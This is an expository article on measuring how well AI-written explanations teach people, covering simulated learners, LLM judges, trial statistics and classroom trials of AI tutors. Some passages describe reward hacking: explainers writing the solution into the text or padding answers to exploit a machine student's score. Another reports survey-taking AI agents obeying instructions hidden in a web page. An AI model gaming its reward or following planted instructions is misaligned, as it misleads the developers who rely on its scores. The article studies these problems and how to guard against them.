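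They then retrained the model on either the questions it had unlearned or explanations from another language model that acted as a coach. Both methods restored part of its accuracy. One question was about a Python command that links a new error to the error that caused it. Before coaching, the model answered that the command hides the original error for security. Afterwards, it chose the right answer and explained it correctly.

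In Song and colleagues' example, the model was answering the same question again, so the example doesn't show transfer. They also didn't compare the model with human novices, who may hold different misconceptions and learn at a different rate. Some of the original knowledge may survive unlearning, which would make relearning faster than first-time learning. They state in their abstract that unlearning produced more novice-like answers than instructions alone, but they list a comparison with instructed models as future work.

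Another approach is to train simulators on the records of real learners. In *StudentSim*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built simulators of 60 people who were playing chess, writing in English as a second language or doing mathematics. They trained a general simulator for each subject on many people's records, then adapted it to each person. In chess, the simulators chose the same move as the real player 51% of the time, compared with 23% for GPT-5.4 when it was given the player's history and told to imitate that player.

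Yang and colleagues also measured how often a simulator corrected a mistake after reading a tutor's advice. In chess, their simulator did so 91% of the time, compared with 72% for GPT-5.4. But this score measures how often the simulator reached the correct move, not how often it did what the real player would have done. A simulator that learned from every piece of advice would score 100%, even if real players ignored or misunderstood half of it. The study is good evidence that a simulator can reproduce people's moves, but not that it learns as they do.

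Such gaps in validation are common. *Simulating Students with Large Language Models* (Marquez-Carpintero, Lopez-Sellers and Cazorla, 2025) cites a review of research from 2010 to 2019 in which almost half of the studies with simulated learners had no formal validation.

### Imitating learners' ratings

A simpler task for a language model is to predict how students will rate a piece of feedback. *How Well Can LLMs Simulate Real Learner Evaluations of Educational Feedback?* (Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues, 2026) studied this using ratings from 321 Japanese high school students, who had answered biology questions and rated AI-written feedback from 1 to 3 on six criteria, such as how easy it was to understand.

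The researchers averaged the ratings for each type of feedback and criterion, then compared the students' averages with those of six language models. When the models had no information about the students, the rank correlations ranged from 0.06 to 0.64 across the models. The models predicted individual students' ratings less accurately, with correlations often around 0.1. The highest was 0.48, for a model that was given a description of the student's personality and six of their other ratings.

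The models tended to overrate comprehensive feedback. GPT-5's average rating differed from the students' by a point or more in 65 cases, and was higher in all of them. In 29 of these cases, the feedback was the type meant to cover everything needed for the correct answer.

Even perfect predictions of these ratings would not measure learning, because the dataset doesn't record whether the feedback helped students solve new problems. For instance, a model that accurately imitated the physics students' ratings would have rated the lecture higher than the more effective active class.

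### What to ask an LLM judge

Researchers can also ask a language model to assess an explanation without having it play a student. The wording of the question can matter a great deal, as Arunkumar V (2026) found in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, a study of explanations for denied requests. In one case, a family applied for public housing but had assets above the limit and owned a suitable home, either of which was enough for a refusal. A language model explained only that the family's assets were too high. This was true, but if the family reduced its assets and applied again, it would be refused again because of the home.

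Arunkumar V wrote seven sets of rules as computer programs, covering areas such as food assistance, student aid and access to documents. The programs could check whether changing the facts mentioned in each explanation could reverse the decision. Three LLM judges then rated explanations of denials that had several reasons, scoring separately from 1 to 5 whether the stated reasons were correct and whether acting on the explanation would work.

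The study scored each judge by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen useful explanation gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen useless one, with ties counting as half. Suppose a judge rates three useful explanations 5, 4 and 4, and two useless ones 4 and 2. The useful explanation has the higher rating in four of the six possible pairs and ties in the other two, so the AUROC is (4 + 1)/6, or about 0.83. Random ratings would give about 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

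| Judge | Are the reasons correct? | Would acting on it work? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.62 | 0.97 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.57 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.56 | 0.67 |

Ratings of correctness barely separated the useful explanations from the useless ones. The judges gave 84% to 89% of the explanations a 4 or 5 for correctness, since most named a true reason. Asking the judges about the outcome worked much better, but only with a capable judge. Qwen3.8-27B was much less reliable than the others, which nobody could have known without computed answers to check against.

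No applicants took part. The computed standard is generous because an explanation passes if some change to the facts it mentions would reverse the decision, even if it doesn't tell the reader which change to make. When three models wrote explanations that did say what to change, following the advice as written in those that passed reversed the decision only 59% to 64% of the time.

For transfer, the equivalent would be to show the judge a new problem and ask whether someone who had studied the explanation could solve it. This will probably be harder to judge than the effect of changing a fact in an application, which follows from rules that the judge can read. No such rules determine what a novice will remember. Ai and colleagues found that explanations that LLM judges had rated highly gave people no measurable advantage over learning without the explanations.

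### Checking a substitute against people

To validate a substitute, researchers can score the same explanations with the substitute and with human learners, then compare the two rankings. They should choose many explanations that differ in quality, author and length, and record the substitute's scores before they see any human results. They then measure each explanation's transfer score with people and calculate Spearman's rank correlation:

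ρ = 1 − 6Σd²/[k(k² − 1)].

Here k is the number of explanations and d is the difference between an explanation's two ranks. The result is 1 if the rankings are identical, around 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if they are opposite. This invented example has five explanations.

| Explanation | Rank by substitute | Rank by human transfer | d² |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 1 |
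| D | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| E | 5 | 4 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 8, so ρ = 1 − 48/120 = 0.6. This is weak evidence that the rankings are related, because two unrelated rankings of five explanations would agree at least this well about 18% of the time. Pruthi and colleagues compared only three kinds of highlighting with people, which is too few to validate a ranking.

The choice of explanations affects the correlation too. If half of them are nonsense, almost any substitute will get a high correlation by ranking the nonsense last, even if it can't tell a good explanation from a mediocre one. Researchers should therefore also calculate the correlation among explanations that a developer might use. A useful substitute should beat simple rules, such as preferring the shorter text.

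Human transfer scores are noisy, so even a perfect substitute would not match them exactly. Researchers can estimate the noise by splitting the participants at random into two halves and ranking the explanations separately with each half's scores. If the two rankings agree only weakly, a weak correlation with the substitute may come from noise in the human data, and the trial needs more participants.

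### Correcting machine scores with a small human sample

A machine substitute that consistently overestimates human transfer scores can still be useful if researchers measure its error. Suppose a developer wants to know the average transfer score of a new AI's explanations. The machine predicts an average of 12 percentage points for 1,000 explanations. The developer draws 50 more explanations at random from the same AI and tests them on people. For these 50, the machine predicts an average of 11 points, but the average human score is only 5. The machine overestimates by about 6 points, so the corrected estimate is 12 − 6 = 6 points.

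Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference. Its basic formula for an average is

estimate = (1/N) Σ f(Xᵢ) + (1/n) Σ [Yⱼ − f(Xⱼ)].

The first sum covers the N explanations that have only a machine prediction, f(X). The second covers the n explanations that also have a human transfer score, Y. In the example, N is 1,000 and n is 50. The estimate of 6 points is higher than the 5 from the human tests alone because the machine predicted slightly lower scores, on average, for the 50 tested explanations than for the rest.

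The method helps if the machine's errors vary less than the human scores do. Suppose the standard deviation is 7 points for the predictions, 8 for the human scores and 5 for the errors, Y − f(X). The standard error, which measures how far an estimate typically falls from the truth, is

√(7²/1,000 + 5²/50) ≈ 0.74 points.

With the 50 human scores alone, the standard error would be 8/√50, or about 1.13 points. Without the machine, the developer would have to test about 117 explanations on people to match the precision achieved with it.

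If the predictions were almost unrelated to the human scores, the errors might have a standard deviation of 10 points. The standard error would then be about 1.43, which is worse than ignoring the machine. A refined version of the method avoids most of this loss by multiplying all the predictions by a weight. The researchers estimate this weight from the data, and it is close to zero for a useless machine.

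The correction applies to the average, so it can't show which individual explanations the machine has misjudged. The correction also requires a random sample. If the developer tested only the explanations with the highest predictions, the measured error wouldn't apply to the rest. To compare two AIs, the developer needs a human sample from each, because a judge that overrates long explanations will make larger errors for the AI that writes longer ones.

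### Training an explainer on a student's results

Developers can also use a machine student's results to train the AI that writes the explanations. They usually do this with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many outputs and training makes those with higher rewards more likely. *Teaching Teachers How to Teach*, a 2025 blog post, proposes a simple version but reports no results. A teacher model writes several explanations of something it knows, a student model reads each one and answers questions, and the student's score is the teacher's reward.

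*Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (2025) describes a method with a more detailed reward. The teacher model receives a question and its solution, and writes an explanation connecting them. The reward rises with the probability that the student model assigns to the correct solution after reading the explanation. It depends on the least probable part of the solution as well as the average, so making only the easy parts more likely is not enough for a high reward.

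A teacher could exploit this reward by writing the solution into the explanation, so another term penalises steps to which the student assigns low probability given only the question. This encourages the teacher to reach the solution through steps that make sense to the student. But the student still has the explanation when the researchers measure the probability, so the reward is based on assisted performance.

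Some systems train explainers to help machines rather than human learners. *Explanation-Guided Distillation for Human-Aligned LLM-Judges* (2026) describes an explainer whose reward depends on how much its explanations help another model rate answers. These explanations can serve that purpose even if only a machine can use them.

Yang and colleagues used their simulators to train a chess tutor for people. The tutor read about a real player's mistake and wrote advice. A simulated player then chose a new move, and the tutor's reward depended on how much better that move was. Competitive chess players later rated advice from three versions of the tutor in 74 assessments.

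| Training | Free of misleading errors | Teaching quality, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 75.7% | 2.99 |
| Reward from GPT-5.4 acting as the player | 71.6% | 3.08 |
| Reward based on StudentSim | 90.5% | 3.31 |

The tutor trained with GPT-5.4 as the student gave slightly less accurate advice than the one without reinforcement learning, but the difference was three assessments out of 74 and could easily be due to chance. The higher accuracy of the tutor trained with StudentSim is more convincing, but the simulated player may not be the cause. That tutor's reward also penalized misdescribing the board, while the GPT-5.4 version had no such penalty. The experts rated the advice without testing whether it made anyone better at chess.

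A student is easiest to exploit when it already has the knowledge. An explanation of the cable problem consisting only of "use binary search" could raise a language model's score to 100%, because the term is enough for it to recall the halving method. A technician who has never heard of binary search would learn nothing from it. *Teaching Teachers How to Teach* notes that similar earlier methods focused on bringing out abilities the student already had.

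A simulator can also learn too readily. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026), a review of research on AI tutors, warns that simulated students can make teaching look more effective than it would be with real ones, and that a tutor can adapt to learning patterns that no real student has. For instance, if the simulator accepts every correction at once, the tutor gets no training in dealing with misconceptions that persist.

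Training can also exploit the scoring formula, even if the student or checker makes no mistakes. *Procedure without Judgment* (2026) reports an experiment in which small language models learned to name the facts that were enough to determine a decision. A program checked the answers exactly, but the reward put more weight on including every necessary fact than on leaving out unnecessary ones. Within 25 training steps, the models were padding their answers. An explainer could learn to pad its lessons in the same way if its student never gets tired and has no time limit.

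Developers can make exploitation harder by removing the explanation before the student's test, limiting the text's length, and using several different students. They also need to keep testing new explanations on people as training continues, because training favours whatever the machine overrates, and a correction measured beforehand may no longer hold. If the machine scores keep rising while the human transfer scores stay the same, the explainer is learning to exploit the substitute, and further training against it won't help people.

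## Testing many explanations on many people

The number of participants researchers need depends mainly on how small a benefit they want to detect, whether they are checking machine scores or comparing two AIs.

### How many people a trial needs

Researchers usually plan a trial to have an 80% chance of detecting a real benefit of a chosen size, which they call its power. They also accept a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none. With two equal groups, each group then needs

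n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²/d² ≈ 15.7/d² people.

Here d is the benefit in standard deviations. The numbers in brackets are positions on the standard bell curve, with 1.96 corresponding to the 5% risk of a false alarm and 0.84 to the 80% power.

Adjusting for a pretest reduces the number of people a trial needs. If the pretest and the final test have a correlation of r, the trial needs 1 − r² times as many people, so a correlation of 0.7 roughly halves the number.

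| True benefit, in standard deviations | People per group | People per group with a pretest correlated 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 63 | 32 |
| 0.2 | 392 | 200 |
| 0.1 | 1,568 | 800 |

Detecting a benefit half as large takes four times as many people. A short pretest reduces the number of people needed by less than the table suggests, because luck affects scores more on a short test. If the pretest's correlation with the final test is only 0.4, it reduces the number by just 16%.

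Studies often need to be large enough to detect small benefits. In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025), 334 university students prepared for an exam, some with access to an AI tutor, and access raised scores by 0.23 standard deviations. Reliably detecting a benefit of that size takes about 300 people per group without a pretest. The difference in effect between two competent explanations of the same thing is probably smaller than the difference between having a tutor and not having one, so comparing two explanations could easily take more than a thousand people per group.

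### How many explanations a trial needs

Suppose researchers want to know which of two AIs writes better explanations. They take one explanation from each and test both on thousands of people. They will learn which of the two explanations is better, but it may come from the AI that usually writes worse ones.

The standard error of the difference between the two AIs is

√[2(τ²/k + σ²/N)].

N is the number of people who read each AI's explanations, and σ is the standard deviation of their scores. k is the number of explanations from each AI, and τ is how much the true benefit varies from one explanation to another by the same AI. The next table assumes that σ is 1 and τ is 0.2.

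| Explanations per AI | People per AI | Standard error | Difference the trial would detect 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 0.29 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 4,000 | 0.28 | 0.79 |
| 10 | 400 | 0.11 | 0.32 |
| 40 | 400 | 0.08 | 0.23 |

If each AI provides only one explanation, testing ten times as many people barely improves the comparison. Spreading the original 400 people over 40 explanations improves it a great deal, even though only ten people read each one. The researchers should draw the explanations at random from what each AI writes, and have both AIs explain the same topics so that neither gets the easier ones. Their analysis must account for variation between explanations as well as between people. Otherwise, they will mistake a lucky explanation for proof of a better AI.

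Testing one explanation is enough if the claim is about that explanation, such as a leaflet every patient will receive. The circuit-testing trial used one text written by a language model for each step of its lesson, so its result is good evidence about those texts but weaker evidence about language models in general.

Classrooms create a similar problem. Pupils in one class share a teacher and a timetable, so their scores resemble each other, and the twenty-fifth pupil adds less information than the first. If researchers assign whole classes to a condition, they have to multiply the number of pupils by

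1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the class size and ρ is the share of the variation in scores that lies between classes. With 25 pupils per class and a ρ of 0.1, the multiplier is 3.4. A trial that needed 392 pupils per group now needs about 1,330, or 54 classes. Assigning pupils individually within each class avoids most of this cost, though pupils who sit together may show each other their explanations.

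### What a trial costs

Recent studies of ordinary adults paid online participants roughly $12 to $15 an hour. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), a legal study, paid about $12 an hour on the recruitment platform Prolific. *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate* (Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues, 2026) paid £9 an hour. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) paid $1.25 for a five-minute survey, or $15 an hour.

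If a pretest, a lesson and a final test take 30 minutes, and the platform adds a fee of one third, each participant costs $8 to $10. With a good pretest, comparing two groups costs $3,200 to $4,000 if the expected benefit is 0.2 standard deviations, and $12,800 to $16,000 if it is 0.1. A university department can afford that for one question. A developer testing 1,000 draft explanations on 200 people each would need 200,000 participants and $1.6 million to $2 million, plus the cost of a comparison group.

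When the learners have to be specialists, recruiting enough of them may be harder than paying for the study. *Generative Gap Filling* gathered about 500 responses from Prolific but only 48 from lawyers and judges.

### Sharing test problems

Writing and checking good test problems takes time, so researchers can build a shared collection, called an item bank, and draw on it for many trials. Different people then answer different problems, and a plain percentage would be unfair to anyone who got the hard ones. Item response theory solves this by estimating the difficulty of each problem and the ability of each person together. In a common version, the probability of a right answer is

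P = 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

θ is the person's ability, b is the problem's difficulty, and a is how sharply the problem separates people just below that difficulty from people just above it. Take a boiler fault with b = 1 and a = 1.5. Someone with an ability of 0 has an 18% chance of diagnosing it, and someone with an ability of 1 has a 50% chance. Once a few hundred people have answered each problem, a new learner's answers to any selection from the bank give an estimate of θ on the same scale.

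A computer can also choose each problem to suit the learner. Such adaptive tests can be shorter because a problem is most informative when the person has an even chance of solving it. If a is the same, about five problems that the person has a 95% chance of solving provide as much information as one with an even chance.

But a single θ can hide differences between problems where the explained rule works and problems where it fails, so researchers still need to compare the groups on each type of problem. They also have to keep the problem bank away from the AIs that write the explanations. Even with a shared scale, they need a comparison group, since next year's participants may differ from this year's.

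### Sending more people to the better explanations

An ordinary trial shows bad explanations to as many people as good ones. Adaptive assignment instead gives more new participants the explanations that have worked best so far. An early example is AXIS, which Joseph Jay Williams and colleagues described in 2016. It asked people solving mathematics problems to write explanations, showed these to later learners, and used those learners' ratings to decide which explanations to show more often.

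AXIS made that decision using Thompson sampling. For each explanation, it keeps a range of plausible values for how good the explanation is. When a new learner arrives, it picks one value at random from each range and shows the explanation with the highest value. At first the ranges are wide, so it shows every explanation. As results come in, the ranges narrow and it shows the weaker explanations less and less often.

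Learners who saw the explanations AXIS chose learned more than learners who saw only answers, and about as much as those who read an experienced instructor's explanations. But AXIS chose explanations by how helpful learners found them, and learners can rate a text highly even if it teaches them little. The same method could instead choose explanations by how well learners answer a new problem, although testing them a week later would slow it down.

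Adaptive assignment is better for finding a good explanation than for measuring how good it is. An explanation with an unlucky start gets few further readers, so its average tends to stay too low. The winner's average tends to be too high. If 20 explanations are equally good and 50 people read each one, the highest average will typically be about 0.26 standard deviations above the true value by luck alone. Researchers therefore have to test the winner again on new people, in a trial with fixed groups.

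### Experiments inside learning platforms

A learning platform already has learners, problems and records of every answer, so adding an experiment takes little extra work. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that reached 6,997 middle-school pupils in Hamilton County, Tennessee, within a week.

The pupils spent a class period on NUMI, a mathematics practice platform built for the study. NUMI randomly assigned them to different versions of the practice when they logged in. Half could get hints and step-by-step guidance from an AI tutor, while the other half saw a worked solution after a mistake. Half of each group had to answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on. Each pupil practised one of two topics, chosen at random, and took a short test on both about a week later.

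Among pupils under the three-in-a-row rule, 40.2% of those with the AI tutor correctly answered the delayed question on the first exercise they had practised, compared with 37.0% of those without it (p = 0.065). The two groups did about equally well on the matching question about the topic they had not practised, which makes it less likely that the AI group was simply better at mathematics.

Even this trial was too small to detect such a difference reliably. A gap of 3 percentage points on one right-or-wrong question requires about 3,900 pupils per group, and this comparison had roughly 1,600. Asking each pupil more questions would have been cheaper than recruiting more pupils. If answers to similar questions have a correlation of 0.3, averaging four of them instead of using one cuts the number of pupils required by about half.

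### Participants who answer with AI

Online participants can ask an AI for the answers, in which case their transfer scores partly measure the AI's accuracy. Suppose 20% of each group in the boiler example did this, and the AI was right 95% of the time. The explanation group's score would rise from 60% to 67%, and the examples-only group's from 52% to 60.6%. The explanation group's lead would shrink from 8 points to 6.4, and detecting it would take over 50% more people.

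Unequal AI use distorts the results more than equal use does, and people who learned less from the lesson have more reason to cheat. If 30% of the examples-only group and 10% of the explanation group used the AI, the groups would score 64.9% and 63.5% respectively, and a helpful explanation would look harmful.

Estimates of how many online survey responses involve AI vary widely. In surveys of 250 people in July and August 2025, Xu and Malkin suspected AI use in under 10% of responses on Prolific and over 80% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. They relied on signs such as pasted text and could not confirm that AI was used. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) reports an "alarming rate" of answers that seemed to come from bots in a Prolific study without bot protection. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*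 describes a preprint whose detection tool flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but about 16% of 400 responses from a thirteenth. Prolific funded that study and made the tool.

AI agents can click through a whole study by themselves, and they have become cheap enough to make cheating profitable. In January and February 2026, Rilla and colleagues had nine agents complete a survey 40 times each. Human participants had earned £0.75 for the same survey. The cost of running the agents ranged from electricity alone, for models on the researchers' own computer, to $1.81.

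Each agent failed at least one check, but no check caught them all. Two commercial agents pasted text in every run, which can be detected by logging pastes. The three agents built entirely from freely available parts never pasted, but in every run they obeyed one of the instructions the researchers had hidden in the page. The agents differed most from humans in the answers they wrote in their own words, but that comparison used averages over many runs, and judging one participant is harder. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (Wang, Mamaev and Leckie, 2026) found that text detectors did little better than chance against agents that imitated a whole respondent, and that combining behavioural clues worked better.

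Other checks look promising. *Generative Gap Filling* cites a study in which 98% of people on Prolific passed a video-based attention check, compared with 17% of agents. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* describes a tool that flags people who paste text or press too few keys for the length of their answer.

These checks work less well for a transfer test with multiple-choice problems. A participant can photograph the question with a phone and click the answer an AI gives, leaving no pasted text or missing keystrokes. Time limits make this harder, but screen recordings catch only what happens on the same device. Researchers could also include a few problems that an AI solves easily but hardly any novice could, and treat right answers to several of them as a sign that the participant may have used an AI. For an important result, they should repeat the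 test with a smaller group in a supervised room.

Asking people not to use AI is easy. Xu and Malkin found no suspected use among 50 Prolific participants they had asked not to use it, although use on Prolific was already low. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk reduced suspected AI use but also led to worse answers. Whichever method researchers choose, they should set exclusion rules beforehand and apply them equally to every group.

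### People who leave before the delayed test

Some participants will not return for a delayed test. If 30% drop out, a trial that needs 400 people at the end has to start with about 570.

Recruiting extra people makes up for the sample size lost to dropout, but it doesn't remove the bias dropout can cause. Suppose an explanation has no effect, and two groups of 200 would both average 50% on the delayed test if everyone took it. Forty people leave each group. In the comparison group they leave at random, so the expected average stays at 50%. In the explanation group, the people who leave found the text confusing and would have averaged 30%. The remaining 160 average 55%, so the explanation appears to have a 5-point benefit. Comparing dropout rates would not reveal this bias, because the rates are identical.

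Researchers can use pretest scores to check whether the people who dropped out of each group were alike at the start. They can also calculate how the result would change if the missing people had done especially well or badly. The best protection is to keep dropout low. In the NUMI trial, teachers gave the delayed test during class, and 6,327 of the 6,997 pupils took it. In online studies, researchers can hold back much of the payment until the second session.

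### An AI tutor that lowered university grades

Trials in schools and universities can include thousands of students over months, but they are still rare. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026) found only 20 studies with strong evidence of cause and effect among more than 800 papers available by October 2025. AI usually improved students' work while they had access to it, but had mixed effects on what they could do without it.

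Liu, Sweet and colleagues ran one of the largest trials since then, reported in *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*. They studied 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors at the University of Maryland in the autumn of 2025. They grouped instructors who taught the same or similar courses, then randomly chose which of them would add a GPT-4o-based assistant to their course websites that could draw on the course materials.

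Among sections of the same course, access to the tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations. Across all courses, the estimated drop was 0.29 standard deviations, significant only at the 10% level. In the same-course comparison, participation in online course activities, such as quizzes and discussions, fell by 0.90 standard deviations. Liu and colleagues suggest that the tutor may have displaced other ways of studying.

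The education researcher Brendan Bartanen disputes this reading in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* (2026). Bartanen points out that only about 15% of the students with access ever used the tutor, and about 40% of those used it just once. Only two instructors had the tutor set to guide students towards an answer at the end of the term. By default, it gave the answer straight away.

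If the tutor affected only the students who used it, and about 15% of students in the same-course sections also used it, the users' grades must have fallen by an average of 0.37/0.15, or about 2.5 standard deviations. That would take an average student into the bottom 1% of the class. A loss that large from a few questions to a chatbot is hard to believe, so at least some of the effect must have another source. Instructors with the tutor may have taught differently, or having it may have encouraged students to use other chatbots.

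The result could also be due to chance, because the trial assigned 30 instructors rather than 2,379 individual students. If a tenth of the variation in grades lay between instructors, the sample would provide about as much information as 270 independent students. Comparing similar courses recovers some of the lost precision, but a few strict graders in one group could still shift the result. The trial gives universities a reason to be cautious about adding such a tool, but it provides very little evidence about the quality of the explanations, since most students never read one.

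### Two years with Khanmigo

In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) tested Khanmigo, an AI tutor that nearly every pupil tried. It is made by Khan Academy, a non-profit that offers online lessons and exercises, and it asks guiding questions and withholds the answer. Over two school years, in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, they randomly chose grades within each school to use Khan Academy with Khanmigo during remedial mathematics sessions. The other grades kept their usual sessions, which often included other practice software.

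The pupils assigned to the program gained an extra 1.3 national percentile ranks per term, or about 0.06 standard deviations over a school year. In the second year, when they practised more, the gain was about 0.08. Oreopoulos and Low estimate that a full year of active participation in that second year produced a gain of 0.14. This estimate assumes that the program did nothing for pupils after they left the remedial sessions, so it is too high if they kept some of the benefit. In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Sal Khan, who founded Khan Academy, calls the 0.14 estimate "the number I want to anchor on". Khan Academy did not design or run the trial.

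None of these numbers measures Khanmigo's explanations. In the second year, 96% of pupils messaged the tutor at least once, but the median pupil did so in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Only 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Most messages were bare answers to the tutor's questions or clicks on suggested prompts. The gains were also similar to those earlier research found for Khan Academy practice without AI, and Oreopoulos and Low conclude that the extra practice probably produced the gains.

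The program cost only about $15 per pupil per year, so it may be worth buying even if the tutor adds nothing. A school deciding whether to adopt it needs to know the effect of the whole package, but grading the explanations requires a different experiment.

Some trials can't measure anything because participants don't use the tool enough. Chalkbeat's *Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem* (2026) reports on an AI tutor in two school districts where pupils used it so little that one researcher said, "We never really got close enough to the dosage needed to find out."

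Comparing heavy users with light users doesn't solve this. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes a study of 6,000 pupils in Arizona. Those who solved at least two problems a week with an AI tutor scored 0.11 standard deviations higher in mathematics than similar pupils who used it less. But the frequent users may have scored higher because they were keener on mathematics.

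### Practice with AI, then an exam without it

Students can also use an AI heavily and learn less. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned classrooms at a Turkish high school, with nearly a thousand students in total, to practise mathematics with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, a version designed to give hints instead of answers, or only textbooks and notes. Everyone then took an exam without AI.

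| Help during practice | Practice grades, compared with no AI | Exam grades, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Chatbot that gives hints | 127% higher | No clear difference |

Both chatbots looked worth recommending on assisted performance alone, but the exam shows that the ordinary one did harm, probably because students used it to get answers and so did less of the work themselves. This doesn't show that its explanations were bad, since the clarity of an explanation makes no difference to a student who copies only the last line. The hint-giving version largely avoided the harm, but it changed what students had to do as well as what they read.

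Outcomes can also improve without any change in the tutor. The Hechinger Report describes a study of close to 800 Taiwanese high school students who all learned Python with the same AI tutor, while the researchers varied how the system chose practice problems. According to AEI, an American think tank, students whose problems adapted to their progress scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on a handwritten exam, almost entirely because they were more engaged. If one of two rival tutors also chose better problems, comparing their students' exam results would overstate how much that tutor's explanations helped.

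### What a platform must randomise

To isolate an explanation's effect, a platform has to keep everything else the same. The NUMI trial came closer to this than the other field trials, because both groups had the same videos and problems, and the comparison group had worked solutions. But the AI tutor also asked questions and gave hints before the first attempt. After a mistake, pupils with the tutor were 8.5 percentage points more likely to get the next question right, but took almost three minutes longer to reach their next correct answer. The trial therefore measured the effect of the whole tutor, including the extra time pupils spent on each mistake.

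A stricter experiment would show each pupil who makes a mistake one randomly chosen text, such as the platform's standard solution or an explanation by one of two AIs. Each text would appear automatically, at the same point after the mistake and for the same minimum time. All pupils would then do the same practice problems without a chatbot, and later take a test of new problems on that topic without help.

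The platform should randomly choose a source of explanations for each pupil, separately for each topic. Every pupil then sees explanations from several sources, so differences between pupils largely cancel out. Topics that build on each other need to share a source, because a good explanation of fractions could otherwise raise the score for a poor explanation of percentages.

A second random assignment can test whether pupils use the explanations. Some pupils would see the explanation automatically, and others would have to click a button to see it. If pupils learn more only when it appears automatically, the explanation works but too few pupils open it, so rewriting it will help less than changing when it appears.
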